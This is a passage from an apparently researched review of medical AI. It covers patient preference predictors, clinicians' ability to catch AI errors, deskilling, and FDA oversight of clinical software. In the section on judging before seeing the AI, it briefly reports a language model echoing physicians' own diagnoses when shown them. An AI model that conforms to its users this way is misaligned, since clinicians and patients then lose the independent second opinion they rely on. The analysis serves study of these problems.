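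No AI system that predicts what a patient would want is known to guide real treatment decisions. Huang and colleagues found 11 studies of AI in palliative care for older adults, none of which tested such a system. A relative could still describe their mother to an ordinary chatbot and ask what she would have chosen, but nobody has tested how reliable the answer would be.

### Whose reasons should count

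The main argument for these systems is their accuracy, but some philosophers think accuracy is not enough. If 80% of women of a patient's age and religion would refuse a ventilator, that is a fact about other people. She may belong to the other 20%, or share the majority's view for her own reasons. These philosophers hold that a decision made for her respects her autonomy only if it rests on considerations she would have accepted.

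A P4 partly answers this objection because it would use the patient's own words. Critics reply that a machine could not appreciate why the patient held those views. Earp and colleagues consider this a double standard, because doctors normally accept a son's report that his father never wanted to be on a ventilator as evidence, even if the son never understood why. The comparison is fair when the father actually stated the wish. If the model has to infer the wish, its prediction is a guess, as the son's answer would be if he had never discussed the matter with his father.

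Marchegiani (2026) makes a more practical objection in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*. If the patient's messages and records contain relevant evidence of their wishes, the family and doctors would do better to read it themselves, because fine-tuning a model on it strips away who the patient was talking to, when, and whether they were joking. If the records contain no such evidence, the model will still answer, probably by drawing on what people in general say. The answer may sound like the patient, and the family will have no way to tell that it is not based on anything the patient said.

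Marchegiani proposes a Patient Preference Retriever instead. It would search the patient's messages and records for relevant passages and show them word for word, with the date and source, sorted by whether they support or oppose the treatment. The family and doctors would interpret the passages. The tool would extend the search for recorded wishes from hospital files to the rest of the patient's writing.

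The retriever is the better design when a patient has said something clear, but evidence about wishes is often indirect. A woman may never have mentioned ventilators, yet have turned down two operations, complained about a long hospital stay and written admiringly of a friend who stopped chemotherapy. A retriever could find these passages but would leave the family to combine them. A language model could suggest what they imply together, and might notice a pattern that an exhausted husband would miss. Its suggestion would be much safer if it cited the passages it was based on. Earp and colleagues imagine a P4 that cites an email from 1990 as its reason. Language models can invent such sources, so someone would need to find the email before relying on it.

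Some patients may object to the method itself, for instance because they don't want anyone to search their private messages. Earp and colleagues would let people decide in advance whether to have a P4 and which data it could use. People who never considered the question are harder cases. Their surrogates might consent for them, or developers might use only public writing. Public writing may be the least reliable source, though, because people often post a flattering version of their lives.

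Predictions could also be less accurate for some groups. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) points out that medical records often contain less information about the preferences of marginalised patients. Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are also less likely than white patients to have a do-not-resuscitate order, which reflects cultural differences and mistrust of the health system. A model that learned from these orders might use a Black patient's race to predict that he wants CPR, even if he had told his family that he did not.

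### When past words no longer fit

People often misjudge how they would feel about a serious disability. In the Harvard Gazette article *It's inoperable cancer. Should AI make call about what happens next?* (2025), the bioethicist Rebecca Brendel discusses how people adapt to severe injuries. Someone who once said he would rather die than be paralysed may find, a year after an accident, that his life is worth living. A model trained on what he wrote before the accident would predict his earlier view.

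*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) cites a review in which most patients' end-of-life preferences were stable but about 30% changed unpredictably. If 30% of patients have changed their answer to a yes-or-no question, a system that perfectly reproduced everyone's old answers would be right for only 70% of them, and more training data from before the change would not help.

Defenders rightly reply that the same difficulty affects surrogates and advance directives. But a surrogate at the bedside can see that a man with dementia enjoys his meals and his grandchildren's visits, and can take that into account. Earp and colleagues agree that doctors should ask about the current feelings of patients who can still express them. A prediction should carry less weight if the patient has lived with the condition for some time and seems content.

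It is also unclear what a model should predict. Suppose a woman refused injections all her life because she was terrified of needles, although she wanted to live and had no objection to the drugs. A model trained to predict her behaviour would predict that she would refuse a drip. Earp and colleagues think it should predict what fits her deeper values, and so recommend the drip. This is sensible in her case, but it makes the model harder to validate, because researchers can't just compare its predictions with patients' actual choices. Someone has to decide which of a person's wishes are deeper values and which are fears.

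### Relief and pressure on families

Deciding whether a parent should live or die can leave a person distressed for a long time. A prediction might help by giving the family something besides their own memories to rely on and making them feel less alone with the decision. Many patients would want to spare their families this burden. But Shalowitz and colleagues found too little research to say whether making such decisions is good or bad for relatives overall. Some relatives may value having done this last thing for the person they loved.

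In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, researchers interviewed 26 surrogates, people who had made decisions for someone else, and 21 supported using a predictor. The other five would not use one because they had decided according to the patient's best interests. The interviewees wanted surrogates to choose how to make the decision, even if the patient had preferred another way. Some feared that hospitals would use predictions to deny expensive care. Patients may disagree with surrogates about who should decide. Earp and colleagues cite research in which only 21.8% of patients still gave priority to involving their family after learning that surrogates often do not know what patients want.

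Critics also worry that families will defer to the model's prediction. If a daughter believes her father would want to continue treatment, but the model gives an 82% chance that he would refuse, she may feel that she has to prove the model wrong. Language models make this worse because their weak guesses can sound as confident as well-supported conclusions. Doctors can also be swayed by automation bias, and might press the family to accept the prediction.

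Earp and colleagues reply that families already have to explain themselves when they disagree with doctors, that they could choose not to see the prediction, and that the prediction could come with an estimate of its uncertainty. They add that a disagreement with the prediction might be useful if it led a relative to notice that she was acting on her own wishes instead of her father's. These suggestions are reasonable, but nobody has tested them with families. Declining to see a prediction is also much easier than ignoring one after seeing it. A hospital could reduce the pressure by asking relatives for their view and their reasons before showing them the prediction. In German breast screening, radiologists likewise read a scan before the software can raise an alert.

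### Advising the surrogate or replacing them

Shalowitz and colleagues described three ways to use a predictor. It could advise the surrogate, replace the surrogate, or do whichever of these the patient had chosen in an advance directive. Most supporters, including Earp and colleagues, want it to advise the surrogate. A few ethicists argue that a predictor should replace the family if it is more accurate and less biased.

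At present accuracy, replacing surrogates with a predictor would achieve very little. Suppose that, on a yes-or-no question, surrogates are right for 68% of patients and a predictor is right for 70%, and that their mistakes are unrelated.

| | Of 1,000 patients |
|---|---|
| Both are right | 476 |
| Both are wrong | 96 |
| Only the predictor is right | 224 |
| Only the surrogate is right | 204 |

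If the hospital always followed the predictor, correct decisions would rise from 680 to 700, but the hospital would overrule the surrogate in 428 cases and be wrong in 204 of them.

The predictor would be more useful for advising the family. When the surrogate and the predictor agree, they are right 83% of the time, so the family could feel more confident. When they disagree, the predictor is right only 52% of the time, so the family would have reason to look for more evidence, such as old messages or a friend who knew the patient well. Surrogates and predictors probably make some of the same mistakes, because both will struggle with people whose wishes are unusual. Their agreement would then be less reassuring than the 83% suggests.

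A predictor with 85% accuracy would be right in about 73% of its disagreements with surrogates, which would make the case for following it much stronger. That accuracy still would not settle whether to follow it, because a patient might prefer her husband to decide even if he could get it wrong. Replacing surrogates would also require changes to the law in many places.

The case for prediction is strongest for patients who have nobody to speak for them. Six of the 15 people in the Singapore workshops could not name anyone they would trust as their proxy. A doctor or official who has never met them usually decides for such patients, so even a predictor no better than an average surrogate could be an improvement. But these patients would also have no relative to notice that a prediction seemed wrong. Some workshop participants imagined an AI proxy whose decisions a person would have to approve,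 but this approval would add little unless that person knew something about the patient.

Some critics would rather spend the money on helping people write advance directives. Earp and colleagues answer that decades of effort have persuaded too few people to write one. They also cite a review that found no evidence that planning ahead made care more likely to match patients' goals. One proposal combines the two approaches. A model would draft an advance directive from a person's records and writing while they were still well, and the person would correct and approve it. This would avoid the worst problem with validation, because the one person who knows the right answer could check every prediction. The person would need to review the directive as their health changed.

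## How well clinicians catch AI errors

Hospitals rely on clinicians to catch mistakes in AI-drafted notes, radiotherapy outlines and suggested diagnoses, and some laws require such checks. But a reviewer can also replace a right answer with a wrong one, so review makes care safer only if clinicians correct more errors than they introduce.

### When review reduces errors

Suppose an AI system is wrong in a share *e* of cases. A reviewer corrects a share *c* of those errors and wrongly overturns a share *o* of the right answers. After review, the share of cases with a wrong answer is

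*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*o*

The first term is the AI errors the reviewer misses, and the second is the errors the reviewer adds. Review therefore helps only if the reviewer catches more errors than they add, which means *ec* must be greater than (1 − *e*)*o*.

If an AI is wrong in 5% of 1,000 cases, it makes 50 errors. A reviewer who corrects 40% of those errors and overturns 3% of the 950 right answers would fix 20 errors but add about 28 new ones, raising the total from 50 to about 58. More than half of the reviewer's changes would make things worse, even though the reviewer overturns only a small share of the right answers.

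Review gets harder to justify as AI improves, because reviewers have fewer errors to catch and more correct answers they could wrongly change. The table compares the results the same reviewer would get when checking a worse system and a better one.

| AI errors per 1,000 cases | Errors after review | Value of *o* above which review adds errors |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 144 | 10% |
| 50 | 58 | 2.1% |
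| 10 | 36 | 0.4% |

Reviewers may also catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people searching pictures for a type of object missed 7% of the objects when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in 100 did. A doctor reviewing software that has just got 200 cases right in a row is in a similar position.

Counting all errors equally can mislead, because some do far more harm than others. Suppose that five of the 20 errors the reviewer fixed were missed cancers, each as harmful as 20 unnecessary scans, and that all the other errors, including the 28 the reviewer introduced, were unnecessary scans. The reviewer would then have prevented harm equal to 115 scans and added harm equal to 28. Review would be well worth having even though it increased the number of errors. Conversely, a reviewer who dismisses many false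 alarms but abandons a few correct cancer diagnoses because the software disagrees could reduce the number of errors and still leave patients worse off.

The formula compares review with letting the AI act alone. If the realistic alternative is a doctor with no AI, the relevant comparison is between doctors' performance with and without the software. Experiments have tested both comparisons, mostly with written cases or old images.

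### Accepting wrong advice

Automation bias can lead clinicians to accept a false suggestion, which Baltay and colleagues call a commission error, or to overlook a problem that the AI missed, which they call an omission error. They note that omission errors are a particular danger in imaging, because nothing on the screen prompts the clinician to look again.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, the standard categories for how suspicious a mammogram looks. With each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested category that they believed came from an AI system. The suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

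| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Extensive | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists chose the right category only about 46% of the time when the suggestion was wrong (*c*). They also departed from about 18% of the right suggestions (*o*). At those rates, their review would add more errors than it removed for any system that was right more than about 72% of the time.

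That calculation is probably too strict, because it counts any category other than the correct one as an error, even if a neighbouring category would lead to the same care. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, also warns against applying the study's figures directly to practice, because the AI was simulated. The radiologists never graded mammograms without a suggestion, so the study cannot show how many of the mistakes they would have made anyway.

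AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a pilot study published in July 2026. Ten readers interpreted mammograms unaided and then, six weeks later, with commercial AI software. The final analysis covered 60 cases. For 14 cancers that the software failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the software. Eye tracking showed that readers looked at these images slightly less intensively when the software was on.

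False alarms had no such effect. On 14 healthy mammograms that the software wrongly marked, the readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39%. One possible reason is that the software displayed a score beside each mark, and the readers may have found a low score reassuring. In one of these cases, the highest score was 35 out of 100, and the number of readers who would have recalled the woman fell from six to two.

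These results are a warning for breast screening, where a missed cancer does much more harm than a needless recall. However, the researchers chose a set of cases in which the software was wrong almost half the time, so the results do not show that AI makes screening worse overall. In the MASAI trial, which involved ordinary patients, AI support increased cancer detection.

A larger trial in pathology shows that the harm can be small when the software is usually right. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the PulmoFoundation model with eight pathologists. Each diagnosed 658 cases with and without the model, at least four weeks apart. Accuracy was 83.2% without AI and 91.7% with it, a net gain of about 450 correct answers out of 5,264. Agreement between the pathologists also improved, and their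 median time per case fell by 18%.

The pathologists got 8.3% of answers wrong with AI, so at most 8.3% of answers can have changed from right without AI to wrong with it. Some of those would have changed anyway, because pathologists do not always give the same answer twice. The trial is good evidence that AI helped these pathologists, but weaker evidence that they could catch its mistakes, because a gain in overall accuracy can come entirely from cases where the AI was right.

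Studies of automation bias also depend on knowing when the AI is wrong. If researchers grade readers against the same faulty labels that trained the model, a reader who spots a disease that the labels missed gets marked down, and one who agrees with the AI gets credit. Baltay and colleagues rescored their students' answers against a new expert panel and found that whether the students seemed to trust the AI too much depended on how the researchers treated the unclear images.

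### Explanations as a safeguard

If software shows why it reached an answer, a clinician might notice when the reason is bad. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Each reviewed descriptions and chest X-rays of patients with sudden breathing failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. They diagnosed two patients without AI and six with it. For three of those six, the researchers used a model they had deliberately given a systematic bias. Half of the clinicians also saw image-based explanations of the model's predictions.

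| | Change from 73% accuracy without AI |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points |
| Ordinary model with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 points |

The explanations recovered only about two of the 11 points lost to the biased model, a difference that chance could explain. The problem was visible in the explanations, which highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. A clinician who doesn't know how such a model works may assume that the bone density is relevant.

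The harm from the biased model was about four times the benefit from the ordinary one. If a model without explanations behaved like the biased version for more than about one patient in five, clinicians would be better off without it. A hospital may not notice the bias if it affects only one group, such as the very old.

Other studies of explanations are also discouraging. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. AI raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a map of the areas that most influenced the model raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant improvement. The fluent explanations that language models produce may make the problem worse. Bokov and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which such explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis,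 even though the explanations contained significant errors.

An explanation is more useful if the clinician can check it, such as a dated quotation from the patient's record. A coloured patch on an X-ray shows which part of the image the model's answer came from, but not whether the reasoning was sound.

### Rejecting right advice

Doctors can also fail to benefit from AI that outperforms them. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians worked through up to six written cases in an hour, either with GPT-4 and their usual references or with the references alone. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median scores of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

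Some doctors in this trial may never have received good advice, although the result became a standard example of doctors ignoring it. The doctors had to decide what to ask, and an incomplete question could produce a worse answer than the researchers got. The trial was also small, and *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* gives a 95% confidence interval for the effect of GPT-4 that runs from 4 points worse to 8 points better. The same review describes a later trial of 92 physicians planning patients' care, in which GPT-4 raised scores by 6.5 points but added about two minutes per case.

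Some of the same researchers then built a version of GPT-4 that made its advice harder to overlook. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues, one of whom worked for Microsoft, tested it with 70 physicians on the cases from the 2024 trial. Each physician pasted the full case into the system. The AI gave its own diagnoses and next steps, and could then compare them with the physician's in a table that marked where the two sets agreed and disagreed and criticised both sets.

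The trial compared physicians who saw the AI's analysis at different times. One group saw it before writing their answers, while the second group answered first and could revise after seeing it. The second group's initial answers served as the measure of performance without AI.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians without AI | 75% |
| AI as second opinion | 82% |
| AI as first opinion | 85% |
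| AI alone | 87% |

The AI's median score was about 90%, close to its 92% in the earlier trial, so the physicians' improvement probably came from how the new system presented its advice and not from a better model. But the two trials took place about a year apart, and the second group of physicians had more experience with AI.

Neither group did better than the AI alone. The difference was not statistically significant, but the researchers scored only 30 of the AI's unaided answers, too few to detect a small one. A broader review, *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), combined earlier studies and similarly found that people working with AI did not consistently outperform AI alone.

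The physicians who answered before seeing the AI's opinion improved their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases after seeing it, and did worse in 12. This is a net benefit if the new errors were no more serious than the ones corrected. The study did not measure how much harm the changes would have done to real patients.

Wrongly rejecting an AI's advice does more harm with newer models. In Microsoft's study of difficult hospital cases, MAI-DxO was 83% accurate and physicians with access to references were 36% accurate. If their mistakes were unrelated, the AI would be right in about nine out of ten cases where exactly one of them was right. A physician who kept their own answer in every disagreement would lose most of the AI's benefit.

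Doctors are still needed, because a doctor who examines the patient may learn something that was not in the model's input. Overruling the AI makes most sense when the doctor can name such a fact, and much less sense when the doctor has the same information as the model and simply prefers another diagnosis.

Better decisions may have little visible effect on patients, as in the Kenyan study of AI Consult. In a large 2026 trial, a generative AI tool improved the quality of clinicians' decisions but did not significantly change patients' short-term outcomes, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

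### Losing the skill to check

Clinicians who use AI every day may become worse at the task it performs. The best-known evidence of this deskilling is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. It covered four colonoscopy centres in Poland that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to mark possible polyps on video from inside the bowel.

After the centres introduced AI, doctors used it for some colonoscopies and not for others, depending on the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. They measured how often the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. The rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), with a 95% confidence interval for the fall of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors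 had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

A fall of six points would be serious, because people whose adenomas go undetected are more likely to develop bowel cancer. But a before-and-after comparison cannot show that AI caused the fall. The patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas. The doctors also performed more colonoscopies in that period (1,382, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first), so they may have been more tired or hurried.

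Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the colonoscopies with AI, compared with 28.4% of those they had done without it a few months earlier. Randomised trials have generally found that AI increases detection, so something other than lost skill probably contributed to the decline. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to forget how to recognise a polyp. They may instead have grown used to the software's marks and searched less actively without them, a habit that could be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

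A stronger study would include doctors who never get AI over the same period. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) defines the "skilling effect" as the difference in outcomes between decision-makers who have had AI until now but lose it for the current case and those who have never had it. A negative effect means deskilling. The paper also defines a "habituation effect", which compares people who have used AI all along with people using it for the first time. That comparison would show whether clinicians become more careless with AI or learn when to trust it.

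Trials often switch AI on and off at random from one patient to the next. This can give misleading results, because a doctor's work without AI may already reflect what they learned or forgot while using it. Wang and Baiocchi instead propose giving some clinicians AI throughout a trial and others none, while the rest start or stop at staggered times. Only 51 of the 274 randomised trials in their review dealt with changes in behaviour over time.

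It remains unclear whether AI will make doctors less skilled. In Tanner (2026), *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, Eric Poon of Duke Health, a US hospital system, describes how staff already react to an outage: "When the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable." Nabil Chehade, a surgeon at the MetroHealth System in Ohio, is more optimistic. Chehade once worried that surgeons trained in keyhole surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong, but 15 or 20 years later, better technology had made opening it unnecessary for many complications.

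Chehade's example shows that losing a skill can be harmless if nobody needs it any more, but a doctor who supervises AI still needs the skill. Gitau argues that pathologists who leave routine samples to software may lose the familiarity with cells that lets them recognise its mistakes. A hospital that counts on this skill as a safeguard cannot let it disappear. The risk may be greatest for trainees, who could start relying on AI before they have learned to do the work themselves.

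### Judging before seeing the AI

One remedy for automation bias is to have clinicians commit to an answer before they see the AI's. This should reduce anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. In the PRAIM study, German radiologists made their own assessment before they saw the software's cancer alerts.

The evidence does not show that this order improves average accuracy. In Everett and colleagues' trial, physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored three points higher overall, a difference that could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, they scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) compared specialists who made a diagnosis before consulting AI with specialists who used it throughout. Both groups were substantially more accurate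 than they were without AI, and the group that used it throughout did about as well as the other or better.

A likely reason is that judging first makes doctors more attached to their own answers, whether the AI is right or wrong. They catch more of its errors but also reject more of its good advice, so both *c* and *o* rise. When the AI scores 87% and doctors 75%, deferring to it is usually the better choice. Judging first should be most useful when the AI is less accurate, or when the mistakes it makes are very harmful.

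In the second-opinion group, the AI could see the physician's answers, although the researchers had instructed it to analyse each case independently before considering them. In a sample of cases, its list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it had not seen any answers. Language models tend to agree with their users, and a second opinion that copies the first is of little use. A simple remedy is for the software to give the model the case without the physician's answers, then compare the two sets of diagnoses.

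Even if judging a case before seeing the AI's answer does not raise accuracy, it keeps doctors practising their own judgement and leaves a record of what they thought before the AI influenced them. A hospital could use that record to find out how often its doctors change right answers to wrong ones. Judging first added about one minute per case in Everett and colleagues' trial, which is little for a difficult diagnosis but a lot for a mammogram that takes half a minute to read.

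### Showing uncertainty and assigning responsibility

Software can display the probability of each output, so that clinicians know which ones to check more carefully. Dratsch suggested this, according to RSNA, the radiologists' society that published the mammography experiments. Gitau gives the example of a model that rates a cell 52% likely to be a plasma cell. If the screen shows only "plasma cell", the pathologist cannot know that the probability was barely above half.

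These proposals are reasonable but not yet proven. The displayed confidence has to be well calibrated, and clinicians have to understand it. In Baltay and colleagues' study, a displayed confidence of 0% meant that the model's probability of arthritis was 50%. A probability of 75% appeared as 50% confidence, which a reader could easily mistake for a 50% chance of arthritis. Showing uncertainty also cannot help clinicians catch a cancer that the software doesn't mark. The software in the July 2026 mammography study marked only areas that scored at least 10 out of 100, so a cancer that scored 9 was left unmarked, like healthy tissue.

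Dratsch also suggested making users feel accountable for their decisions. Liu and Wu, in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (2026), tested several ways to do this with 96 physicians in China. Each diagnosed ten written cases, saw advice from GPT-5.2, and could change their answer if it differed from the advice.

| What physicians learned about responsibility | Final accuracy |
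|---|---|
| Nothing (control group) | 59% |
| They had full responsibility | 60% |
| They shared it equally with the AI's developers | 50% |
| Cues about responsibility at points of disagreement | 72% |

Telling doctors that they were fully responsible made almost no difference. Equal sharing may have lowered accuracy, though the drop could be due to chance, and it clearly made doctors' confidence match their accuracy less well. Only the cues at points of disagreement helped, perhaps because they came just when a doctor had to choose between two answers. The 13-point gain needs confirmation in a clinic, since each group had only 24 physicians and the cases were adapted from exam questions. But the results cast doubt on the common assumption that doctors will check more carefully just because a policy makes them responsible.

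### Planted cases and AI-free work

A hospital could measure how well its staff catch errors by planting cases with known answers and deliberately wrong AI output. Airports test security screeners in a similar way, using software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of bags. If radiologists caught 12 of 30 planted errors, the hospital would estimate *c* at 40%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 25% to 58%. The hospital would also need to plant cases where the AI was right, to estimate *o*.

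Planted cases might also keep reviewers alert by making errors less rare, though there is little evidence on whether this works in medicine. The cases take time away from real patients, and the hospital must make sure that none of them enters anyone's record or leads to treatment. Staff might also learn to recognise them. Even so, hospitals could use the method to measure how often their reviewers catch AI errors, which few can do now, and a small trial would cost little.

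Working regularly without AI is the most direct way to maintain a skill, but if AI improves care, patients seen on AI-free days lose that benefit. It may also not be enough to preserve the skill. In the Polish study, doctors did 648 of 1,382 colonoscopies without AI after it was introduced, and their detection rate without it still fell. If deskilling caused the fall, working without AI nearly half the time did not prevent it.

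Practice with feedback might do more, though this too needs testing. Doctors rarely learn soon after a colonoscopy whether they missed something, but they could practise on old recordings or scans for which the right answer is known. No patient would lose the benefit of AI, and the hospital could see whether anyone's performance was slipping.

### Reviewing only selected cases

Clinicians can do more good by reviewing the cases where the AI is most likely to be wrong. Suppose the system that makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases has low confidence in 200 of those cases, and 40 of the errors are among them. The same reviewer, who corrects 40% of the system's errors and overturns 3% of its correct answers, now checks only those 200 cases.

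| Cases reviewed | Errors corrected | Errors added | Final errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| All 1,000 | 20 | 28 | 58 |
| The 200 uncertain ones | 16 | 5 | 39 |

Reviewing only the uncertain fifth of cases gives a better result than reviewing all of them, because the AI is wrong in 20% of the uncertain cases and about 1% of the rest. The reviewer would also have more time for each case, and so might catch more errors.

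PulmoFoundation's developers tested a version of this idea on patients at Nanfang Hospital in Guangzhou, China. Using confidence thresholds set in advance, they calculated that 69% of biopsies and 83% of frozen sections, which pathologists examine while the patient is still in surgery, could go without a second review. The positive predictive value above the thresholds was 100% for biopsies and 99.1% for frozen sections. These results are impressive, but they come from one hospital and do not show that the first pathologist's review could also be skipped.

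Gaube and colleagues call the simplest form of effective oversight "handover", in which people take over when the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence. This is easier for clinicians than spotting a hidden error, but it depends on the software detecting that limit. An overconfident model would send the wrong cases for review. In the example, ten errors remain among the 800 cases that nobody checks, and if those ten are missed cancers, the lower total does not make up for them. A hospital that reviews selectively should therefore also audit a random sample of the confident cases, and set its thresholds according to the harm a missed error would do.

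## Approval and monitoring by regulators and hospitals

Clinicians miss many of the errors AI makes, so patients also depend on checks before and after a system enters use. Regulators examine some medical software before its developer can sell it, but leave much of it unexamined. Hospitals then decide which systems to buy, whether to test them on their own patients, how closely to monitor them and when to stop using them.

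### When software counts as a medical device

In the United States, the FDA's power over a program depends on whether the program is legally a medical device. In 2016 Congress took part of clinical decision support, software that gives a clinician information or advice about a particular patient, out of that category. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out the test. Software escapes regulation only if it meets all four of these conditions:

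- It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests or patterns such as a heart tracing.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a diagnosis, a blood pressure reading or a treatment guideline.
- It supports or advises a health professional, not a patient.
- It lets that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

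Any program that analyzes mammograms or retinal photographs is therefore a medical device, but a program that suggests drugs from a diagnosis and a patient's notes may not be.

The FDA changed its interpretation of these conditions in January 2026. Its 2022 guidance had required software to offer a list of options, even where only one made clinical sense. The FDA now does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The law firm Covington points out in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the agency has not defined "clinically appropriate". Cooley, another law firm, notes in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) that the FDA now extends the same leniency to some risk scores.

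This leniency is called enforcement discretion. The software is still legally a device, but its developer does not have to seek authorisation, and the FDA could change the policy without new legislation from Congress. The agency's examples show that small differences can matter.

| Software the FDA does not intend to regulate | Similar software that it does regulate |
|---|---|
| Predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts them for the next 24 hours |
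| Suggests an antibiotic based on symptoms and past treatment | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
| Drafts a report from a radiologist's findings | Also analyses the image |
| Estimates the risk of death within a year of a lung transplant | Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide urgent care |

A model that flags cancer patients who may die within six months, so that doctors can talk to them about their wishes, could probably reach clinics without FDA review, provided that doctors can see the basis for its predictions.

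### Reviewing the basis for advice

This last condition of the US test comes closest to requiring human oversight. The FDA recommends that developers tell clinicians which patients the software is for, what data it uses, how it was built and tested, and what information is missing for the current patient. In one of the agency's examples, software trained on 100,000 cases suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The decision is not urgent, but the software still counts as a device because its developer does not adequately disclose the inputs or show which of them influenced the recommendation.

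Software for urgent decisions also fails the condition, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to check it. The FDA reasons that automation bias gets worse under time pressure. Cooley objects that doctors make urgent decisions all the time and that the agency cites only a 2004 article from an aerospace institute. One old article is weak support, but later medical experiments justify the concern. The FDA may even be too relaxed about non-urgent decisions, since the radiologists who followed false suggestions in Dratsch and colleagues' mammogram experiment faced no emergency.

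The condition also covers only what the developer intends the software to let clinicians do. The FDA says some developers may need to test whether clinicians can use the information, but no developer has to show that clinicians review it or catch errors when they do. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, explanations did little to help clinicians resist a biased model, so the information that lets a developer avoid FDA review may not protect anyone.

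Language models do not easily meet the test, because a chatbot can cite a guideline but its developer cannot give the doctor a full account of how the model weighed that guideline against the patient's notes. The FDA's guidance mentions AI techniques only in passing. Covington notes that the agency did not address chatbots for clinicians or AI that renews prescriptions, which Utah has allowed by waiving state rules.

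Software that advises patients directly is in principle a medical device, but the FDA chooses not to enforce the device rules for some of it. The agency still does not oversee general-purpose chatbots, according to MedTech Dive.

### What FDA clearance shows

The FDA divides medical devices into three classes by risk. Most AI devices are in the middle-risk class and reach the market through the 510(k) procedure, in which the company shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. This usually requires tests of accuracy, but seldom a trial showing that patients do better.

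This system has been uneven, for example in its treatment of software that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs prompt treatment. The FDA lists sepsis alerts among its examples of devices, but MedCity News (2026) reports that hospitals have run many sepsis tools as general decision support, without FDA review.

The FDA cleared sepsis software from Bayesian Health, the company that helped turn Mayo's palliative referral tool into a product, in a letter dated 30 April 2026 (FDA, 2026). MedCity News calls the software the first cleared AI system that monitors patients continuously for sepsis. The company spent years working with the FDA on how to define sepsis, how the software performed in different hospitals, and the risks of missed cases and too many alerts. MedTech Dive reports that the software reads laboratory results, vital signs, medicines and other records,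 then displays a flag such as "sepsis risk high".

A 2022 study of the company's system found fewer deaths among sepsis patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours. However, patients were not randomly assigned to a quick or slow response, and clinicians may respond faster on well-staffed wards, where patients would do better anyway. The clearance shows that the software met the FDA's standard for accuracy and safety. The study makes a benefit plausible but does not prove it.

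### The FDA's proposals for generative AI

Conventional device software takes a limited set of inputs and gives a fixed kind of output, so a company can test it on a representative sample. Generative AI, which includes language models, accepts almost any question and may answer the same question differently on different days. On 18 August 2026 the FDA asked for views on how to regulate generative AI in medical devices, in a discussion paper titled *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper is not even draft guidance, and the agency takes no position on whether it already has the legal powers it would need.

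The paper would rank risk by how independently the software acts and how serious a wrong output would be. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) describes four degrees of independence.

| What the software does | Example |
|---|---|
| Informs without directing | Gives a risk score for future heart disease |
| Informs in a way that directs action | Strongly urges a patient to seek emergency care |
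| Acts under a clinician's supervision | Starts a set of treatment orders that a clinician oversees |
| Acts alone | Prescribes a drug without a clinician's approval |

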